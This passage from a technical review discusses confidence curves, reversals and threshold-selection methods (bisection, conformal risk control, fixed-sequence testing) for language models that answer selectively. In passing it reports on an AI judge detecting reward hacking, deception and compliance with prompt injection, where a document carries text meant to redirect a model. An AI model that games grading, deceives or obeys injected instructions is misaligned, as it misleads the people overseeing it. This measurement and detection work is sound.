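The first two curves fall throughout. The third has a reversal at its left end, because the first tenth of decisions was 94.4% accurate and the second tenth about 98.6%. That difference would be about five standard errors if the decisions were independent. They were not fully independent, since the pool includes several versions of some items, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

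Guo and colleagues found that this form gives extreme, overconfident probabilities, while the yes-or-no form gives more moderate ones. With extreme scores, many answers may be nearly tied at the top, and confident errors can easily end up among them. At 50% coverage alone, the three forms look almost the same.

### Social bias and mismatched labels

Jev's confidence was informative on most kinds of misbehaviour. Its AUROC was 0.878 for reward hacking (exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing it), 0.846 for compliance with harmful requests and 0.807 for deception. It was only 0.575 for models concealing their uncertainty and 0.355 for social bias, where the most confident 10% of Jev's decisions were all wrong.

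The social bias items compare two outputs that differ in the gender or race of the person described, such as a reference letter for a man and one for a woman. The label is positive if a judge model found a difference that fits a stereotype. About 90% of the items were positive, but Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 35%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the general question they asked Jev does not describe what the label measures.

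Their published scores imply that Jev's yes-or-no decisions matched the label on only 38 of the 199 main items, or 19%. The reversal fits the one-half rule of Jones and colleagues, which says that accuracy on two-way decisions falls as confidence rises if it starts below 50%. The rule assumes symmetric margins, and the margins here may not be symmetric. But when nine in ten labels are positive, a confident "no" will almost always count as an error.

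Jev's probabilities still contained information about the labels. On the two social bias benchmarks with enough negative items to test, its probability of "yes" separated positive from negative labels with AUROCs of 0.678 and 0.886. These figures measure how well Jev detects the labelled behaviour, while the 0.355 measures how well its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. Jev could rank outputs by bias fairly well and still put most of them on the wrong side of 50%.

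Accuracy rose with confidence on a bias test with clearer answers. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, and pooled results from several decision models, including Jev. When the passage gave enough information to answer, accuracy rose from 48.7% for confidence below 0.5 to 96.6% for confidence of 0.9 or more. The subject of bias alone therefore does not make accuracy fall as confidence rises.

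Guo and colleagues found an even stronger reversal in a test of prompt injection, where a document contains text meant to give a model new instructions. Jev's probability that the model had followed the injected instruction had an AUROC of 0.231 against a label that was positive only if the model both followed the instruction and answered the injected task correctly. In 83 of the 89 negative items, the model had followed the instruction but answered wrongly. When they relabelled the items by whether the model had followed the instruction, the same kind of scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, although only seven items were negative.

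### One model on nine benchmarks

A model's curve can be useful on one task and nearly flat on another, even when there are no grading errors. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on nine benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or intend. The table shows the results of keeping only answers with a probability of at least 0.90.

| Benchmark | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage at 0.90 | Accuracy of answers kept |
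|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 89.2% | 81.1% | 95.5% |
| ToMATO | 83.6% | 46.6% | 98.2% |
| CogToM | 81.3% | 60.9% | 95.7% |
| FANToM | 79.6% | 51.1% | 92.7% |
| ToMBench | 76.7% | 54.4% | 90.2% |
| ToMi | 69.7% | 34.3% | 97.7% |
| OpenToM | 60.0% | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 59.7% | 21.4% | 100% |
| SimpleToM | 59.1% | 46.9% | 65.1% |

Accuracy improved on all nine benchmarks, but by very different amounts. Jev kept about 47% of its answers on both ToMATO and SimpleToM, with an error rate of 1.8% on the first and 34.9% on the second. The pooled error rate across all nine is 13.0%, far from the rate on either. Jev made no errors on Hi-ToM, but that result covers only 33 answers, so the true error rate there could be as high as 8.7%.

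Hi-ToM and OpenToM had almost the same accuracy as SimpleToM at full coverage, so low starting accuracy does not explain SimpleToM's poor curve. On OpenToM, stricter thresholds continued to reduce error, from 29.0% at 62.5% coverage to 23.3% at 48.8%. SimpleToM's error was still 35.3% at almost the same coverage.

The mix of questions in SimpleToM may help explain Jev's curve. Jev got 89.2% right on 297 questions about what a character knows, but 44.1% on 594 questions about how the character will behave or whether the behaviour is reasonable. It made about 32 errors on the first kind, so at least 114 of its 146 confident errors were on the second. Those questions have two options, and Jev's accuracy on them was below one half, so its confidence may even be reversed there. A separate curve for each kind of question would show whether it is.

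### Stated confidence and sampled agreement

The way researchers obtain a confidence score can also matter as much as the model. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* compared several methods using Llama-3.1-70B and 2,417 multi-step reasoning questions. In one method, the model stated its confidence after reasoning through the question once. Another used the agreement among ten attempts.

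| Confidence score | Accuracy at full coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated after one attempt | 48.7% | 0.686 |
| Stated probabilities combined over a graph of steps | 43.9% | 0.622 |
| Agreement among ten attempts | 57.2% | 0.766 |
| Agreement at each step, combined over a graph | 56.8% | 0.795 |

Sampled agreement ranked the answers better and also made them more accurate, but it took ten times as many attempts. The graph in the last row came with the dataset and shows which steps depend on which. Estimating agreement at each step gave the best AUROC, though the paper reports that its advantage over ordinary agreement is mostly at intermediate coverage. Some wrong answers still had very high confidence, so the higher AUROC does not guarantee better accuracy at low coverage.

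How well small models' token probabilities track correctness also varies across tasks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a score based on how uncertain a one-billion-parameter Llama model was about each word of its answer had an AUROC of 0.804 on trivia questions with a supporting passage, 0.654 on MMLU and 0.559 on grade-school mathematics. For OLMo-7B on MMLU, the same kind of score was no better than chance (0.503). A score based on how improbable OLMo-7B's answers were under a second model had an AUROC of 0.896, so the errors were detectable, though not from OLMo-7B's own uncertainty.

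## What a reversal does to the choice of a threshold

An operator whose system misses its accuracy target can keep raising the confidence threshold if the curve is monotone, but if the curve has a reversal, raising the threshold can lower accuracy. A reversal also causes several standard procedures for choosing a threshold to lose coverage, and some to lose part of their guarantee.

### One curve and a 90% target

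Suppose a model has the curve below. The last column gives the accuracy of the answers added since the row above.

| Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy of the added answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 86% |
| 20% | 91% | 96% |
| 40% | 93% | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 80% | 65% |

If the target accuracy is 90%, the system can answer 60% of the questions. An operator who wants a safety margin might tighten the threshold to 40% coverage, which raises accuracy to 93%. Tightening it further to 20% coverage lowers accuracy to 91%, and below about 17% coverage, accuracy falls below the target. If the operator accepted only the most confident tenth of the system's answers to be safe, the system would answer a sixth as many questions as the target allows and get 86% of them right.

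Even at 60% coverage, the target holds only for the accepted answers as a whole. If staff double-check only the less confident accepted answers, the most confident ones will go unchecked, and 14% of those are wrong.

### Accepting a middle band

The system could also decline the top tenth and accept the answers ranked between 10% and 40%. Their accuracy is

$$\frac{0.40\times0.93-0.10\times0.86}{0.30}\approx 95.3\%$$

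The top 30% has the same coverage but an accuracy of only about 92.3%, assuming accuracy is constant for the answers between 20% and 40% coverage. So the best rule may exclude the most confident answers.

Whether to use the middle band depends on the target accuracy. No single threshold can reach 95%, because the curve peaks at 93%, but the middle band reaches it at 30% coverage. With a 90% target, dropping the top tenth of answers reduces coverage from 60% to about 52%. Those answers are 86% accurate, compared with 84% for answers ranked between 40% and 60%.

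A rule like this is also easy to fit to noise. On a test of 1,000 items, the top tenth would have 86 of 100 answers right and the middle band 286 of 300, a difference of about three standard errors. On a test of 200 items, similar proportions would be 17 of 20 and 57 of 60, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors.

Cutting the ranking into many small bands makes the problem much worse. Suppose 400 answers each have a 93% chance of being right, and someone divides them into 40 bands of ten and keeps only the bands with no errors. About 19 bands would remain, with a measured accuracy of 100%. On new data, accuracy in those bands would still be 93%, so the selection would cut coverage by about half without improving accuracy.

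### Coverage at a fixed accuracy

Many papers summarise a curve by the coverage it reaches at a chosen accuracy. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines "C@80" as the largest coverage at which selective accuracy is at least 80%. On the unambiguous part of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Google's PaLM model got 51.7% right at full coverage. Its C@80 was 45.4% when the confidence score was the share of sampled answers that matched its main answer, but only 9.0% when the score came from the model judging whether its own answer was true.

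This metric takes the largest qualifying coverage, so failures at lower coverage don't affect it. For the example curve, coverage at 90% accuracy is 60%. If a better score ranked the top tenth below the next three tenths, the metric would still be 60%, although accuracy at 10% coverage would rise from 86% to 96%.

The metric can also jump when a curve has a flat peak. The example curve reaches 40% coverage at 93% accuracy but none at 94%. Reporting the range of coverages that meet the target, here 17% to 60%, would show the failure at low coverage and how close the peak is to the target.

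### Searching by bisection

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm for choosing a threshold takes a target error rate and a set of $m$ labelled answers, sorted by confidence. It starts in the middle of the ranking and computes an upper bound on the true error rate of the answers above that point. If the bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold, otherwise a stricter one. It halves the remaining range each time, for $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps, and returns the last threshold it tested and its bound.

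On the example curve, a 90% accuracy target causes no trouble if there is plenty of data. Accuracy at 50% coverage is 91.2%, so the search moves to looser thresholds and settles near 60% coverage.

With a 92% accuracy target, the search misses the threshold at 40% coverage, where accuracy is 93%. The first threshold it tests has 91.2% accuracy, which is too low, so it moves to 25% coverage, where accuracy is 91.8%, and then to 12.5%, where accuracy is 88%. Both fail, and the search continues into the reversal. With 20,000 labelled answers, it ends after 15 steps at a threshold that accepts only the most confident answer. Even if that answer is right, the bound on the threshold's error rate at 95% confidence is over 99%. The same data would have been enough to certify the threshold at 40% coverage.

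The returned bound is still valid in this example, but it is far from the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn in a footnote that this can happen when the confidence score is badly skewed. An operator therefore needs to check the bound before using the threshold.

The proof also has a gap that matters when the curve has a reversal. It divides the permitted chance of failure among the tested thresholds as if they were fixed in advance, but after the first step each one depends on earlier results. If the curve is monotone, this does not weaken the guarantee of meeting the target. When a threshold that meets the target fails its test by chance, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which also meet it. With a reversal, some stricter thresholds may miss the target, so the search can reach more bad thresholds than the correction allows for. The added risk is probably small, because a bad threshold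 would still have to pass its test by chance. Testing a fixed list of thresholds, and dividing the permitted chance of failure by the length of that list, closes the gap and also avoids getting stuck in the reversal.

### Taking the loosest threshold that passes

A simpler rule is to try every threshold on the labelled answers and take the loosest one whose measured error rate meets the target. Conformal risk control, a family of methods for keeping an expected loss below a limit, justifies a slightly corrected version of this rule when loosening the threshold can move the loss in only one direction. Selective error can rise or fall as the system accepts more answers. With an error limit of 10%, each accepted right answer lowers the number of errors relative to the number allowed by 0.1, and each accepted wrong answer raises it by 0.9.

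*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where the rule fails. With four bands of confidence, 25 labelled answers and a target error rate of 20%, the expected error rate is 20.8%. The rule fails because it selects the loosest threshold that passes, and some thresholds pass only by luck.

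Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the size of the failure depends on how stable the chosen threshold is. Take $n$ labelled answers and one new one, choose a threshold using all $n+1$, then remove one answer and choose again. Let $K$ be the largest number of ranks the threshold can move, whichever answer is removed. For a target error rate $\alpha$, the stability term is

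$$\beta=\frac{2\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\}\;\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $n=1{,}000$ and an average $K$ of 10, $\beta$ is 0.018. Angelopoulos gives $1-\alpha-\beta$ as a lower limit on selective accuracy. Wang and colleagues point out that the bound on the loss implies only the weaker limit $1-\alpha-\beta/r$, where $r$ is coverage. At 60% coverage, selective accuracy in this example could therefore fall 3 points below $1-\alpha$ instead of 1.8.

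$K$ is small if the curve crosses the target once and steeply, but it can be large if the curve stays near the target or peaks just above it. The example curve only just reaches 93%, so with a 93% target and 1,000 labelled answers, removing one correct answer could move the threshold from 40% coverage to none, a jump of 400 ranks. If that happened in one dataset out of ten, the average $K$ would be at least 40, and the stability term would be at least 0.074 before dividing by coverage.

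In practice the term $\beta$ can be tiny. Angelopoulos tested the rule on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled photographs and a 90% accuracy target. He estimated $\beta$ at 0.006 by bootstrap resampling, which has no finite-sample proof here. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy was just below 90% with the uncorrected rule and just above 90% when $\beta$ was subtracted from the permitted error rate. Learn then Test, an older method that treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, was more conservative and its results varied more. Its guarantee is also stronger, since it holds for at least 90% of calibration sets in this experiment, while the stability guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

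Wang and colleagues avoid the instability by limiting the search. They use separate data to find a safe threshold, one that meets the target with room to spare, then search only a limited number of ranks beyond it. The limit is small enough that the error rate would still meet the target even if every added answer were wrong. On a test of common-sense questions with a target error rate of 20%, the safe threshold let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answer 67.3% of questions with 5.4% errors. The limited search raised coverage to 77.5% and errors to 7.8%. On trivia questions, the same model's coverage rose only from 37.2% to 39.0%.

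Under the unrestricted rule, that model answered 63.8% of the trivia questions, with an error rate of 20.2%. This was only slightly above the target, so the safer method gave up a lot of coverage to prevent a small violation. Versions of Learn then Test also kept more answers than the limited search in 51 of 60 settings.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that, without monotonicity, the number of labelled items must be large relative to the logarithm of the number of settings searched. With 200 possible cut-offs, there are 200 thresholds but 19,900 middle bands, each with a lower and an upper limit. The natural logarithm rises from 5.3 to 9.9, so a search over bands needs nearly twice as much labelled data as a search over thresholds for the same protection.

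### Starting from the strictest threshold

Another approach is to accept a threshold only if it and all stricter ones meet the risk target. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) does this by replacing the measured risk at each threshold with the highest measured risk at that threshold or any stricter one. This method meets the target with unlimited data, but whether it does so in finite samples was unknown.

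*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) applied this idea to language models with a target error rate of 15%. The models answered 46.2% of questions about a conversation, with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% of medical exam questions, with an average error rate of 13.8%. The rule needs a minimum coverage to start from because, in its formula, a threshold that accepts nothing has a loss of exactly zero. That is too high to pass, and every looser threshold would fail with it.

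Fixed-sequence testing also starts at the strict end but gives a finite-sample guarantee. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests 200 thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full permitted chance of error, $\delta$, with no correction for the number of thresholds. To accept any bad threshold, the scan must pass the strictest bad one, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This argument does not require a monotone curve, so a reversal cannot break the guarantee, though it can stop the scan before thresholds that would pass.

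The table applies four procedures to the example curve, assuming enough data that sampling error is negligible.

| Procedure | Coverage with a 90% target | Coverage with a 92% target |
|---|---|---|
| Test a fixed list and take the loosest pass | 60% | 45% |
| Bisection | 60% | None that meets the target |
| Strictest first, starting at 10% coverage | None | None |
| Strictest first, starting at 20% coverage | 60% | None |

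Small samples cause early stops even without a reversal, because the scan begins where it has the fewest answers. Kotte tests a threshold only if it accepts at least 20 labelled answers. But even if all 20 are correct, the simplest of the paper's three bounds puts the upper limit on the error rate at 27%, so a scan that begins with exactly 20 answers would stop at once for any target below 27%. At strict targets, the scan certified 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score with this bound and 80 with the most powerful one. Kotte attributes the low numbers to models whose overall error rate is well above the target, but the small number of answers at the start of the scan may also have contributed.

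*Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) reports an ordering problem in a system that speeds up text generation. Settings with a strict acceptance threshold of 0.99 were both slower and riskier than the reference setting, so testing in a fixed sequence could stop early. The paper therefore relies mainly on Holm's correction, which does not require the settings to be ordered.

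A fixed sequence can use any order that does not depend on the calibration data. If earlier data showed a reversal at the left end, an operator could start at 40% coverage and work towards looser thresholds. On the example curve, this would reach 60% coverage with a 90% target and 45% with a 92% target. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) shows that a well-chosen order can help a little. At the main target, a Bonferroni correction approved no answering policy in any of 300 repeated calibrations, while two orders fitted on other problems approved a policy in 23 and 22 of them.

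### Refusing when coverage would be too low

A guarantee on the error rate alone does not set a minimum coverage, so a method can satisfy it by answering very few questions. Reversals are also most common and hardest to check at such low coverage.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum coverage and considers a shift in the data, where the operator has labelled answers from the old data but only unlabelled questions from the new. The algorithm divides the questions into types and gives more weight to labelled answers of types that have become more common. For each threshold on a fixed list, it then computes an upper bound on the error rate and a lower bound on coverage, both for the new data. If any threshold meets both limits, the algorithm returns the one with the highest guaranteed coverage. Otherwise it refuses to certify any. It tests each threshold separately,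 so a threshold that fails in a reversal does not rule out the others.

The algorithm certified a threshold in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. Liu and colleagues recorded no violations in either case. A method that used its estimates without a safety margin showed statistically significant violations in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, the algorithm did not certify a threshold. A later estimate suggested that no threshold could have met both limits.

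In the simulations, halving the gap between the required coverage and the highest achievable coverage roughly quadruples the number of labelled answers needed. The method assumes that the chance of being right on a given question has not changed, so it does not cover cases where the right answers change over time.

### Changing the order of the answers

None of these procedures fixes the ranking, and neither does rescaling confidence with an increasing function. Fixing it requires a score that orders some answers differently, which usually means using information that the old score lacked or misused.

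Declining the whole top tenth is a crude fix, because most of those answers are right. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 items, 12 of the 14 errors in the top tenth come from 20 questions of one type. A new score based partly on question type could rank only those 20 answers lower. The system could then accept the other 80 along with the 300 in the middle band, giving 95.8% accuracy at 38% coverage, compared with 95.3% at 30% for the middle band alone.

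With hand-set weights, the Criteo score's low-confidence group converted more often than its medium group, at 9.31% against 6.92%. Doku repaired the score by keeping the same seven facts about each browsing session, such as the number of adverts seen and clicked, and fitting their weights by logistic regression on 1.97 million sessions. On 844,059 other sessions, the conversion rates were 4.79% in the low group, 7.56% in the medium group and 14.48% in the high group.

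The fitted score predicted conversions only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.66, but it still put the three groups in order. Doku does not give the high group's conversion rate under the old weights, so the figures don't prove that the whole curve had a reversal, though it probably did. If the three fitted groups were the same size, the overall conversion rate would be about 8.9%. The old low group converted at a higher rate than that, so adding it would have raised the running average.

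Refitting does not always help. When Kotte used logistic regression to combine several confidence scores for language models, AUROC improved only marginally and the number of certified combinations did not increase.

A confidence ranking can also get worse when developers improve the model. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on factual questions, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points on every benchmark, but the models' own confidence signals often became less informative, most of all for Llama-3.1-8B.

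The table compares two scores for that model, with coverage fixed within each row. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers vary in meaning. The probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activity, and Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

| Benchmark | Coverage | Error with semantic entropy, before → after training | Error with the probe, before → after training |
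|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 57.2% | 32.09% → 34.80% | 31.49% → 28.31% |
| PopQA | 24.7% | 22.57% → 18.77% | 22.30% → 20.48% |
| TriviaQA | 73.9% | 7.14% → 9.66% | 8.15% → 5.95% |

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model became more accurate overall, but the answers selected by semantic entropy became less accurate. With the refitted probe, the model's better answers led to lower error on all three benchmarks. Across all models, benchmarks and scores, training lowered the area under the risk curve in 28 of 36 cases, so the gain from better answers usually outweighed the loss from a worse ranking. Because these results concern the ranking as a whole, they do not show whether any curve had a reversal.

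After a model update, an operator may therefore need a new confidence score as well as a new threshold. Refitting a probe requires labelled answers from the updated model. Kotte proves that a fitted score keeps the risk guarantee if the data used to fit it are separate from the data used to choose the threshold.
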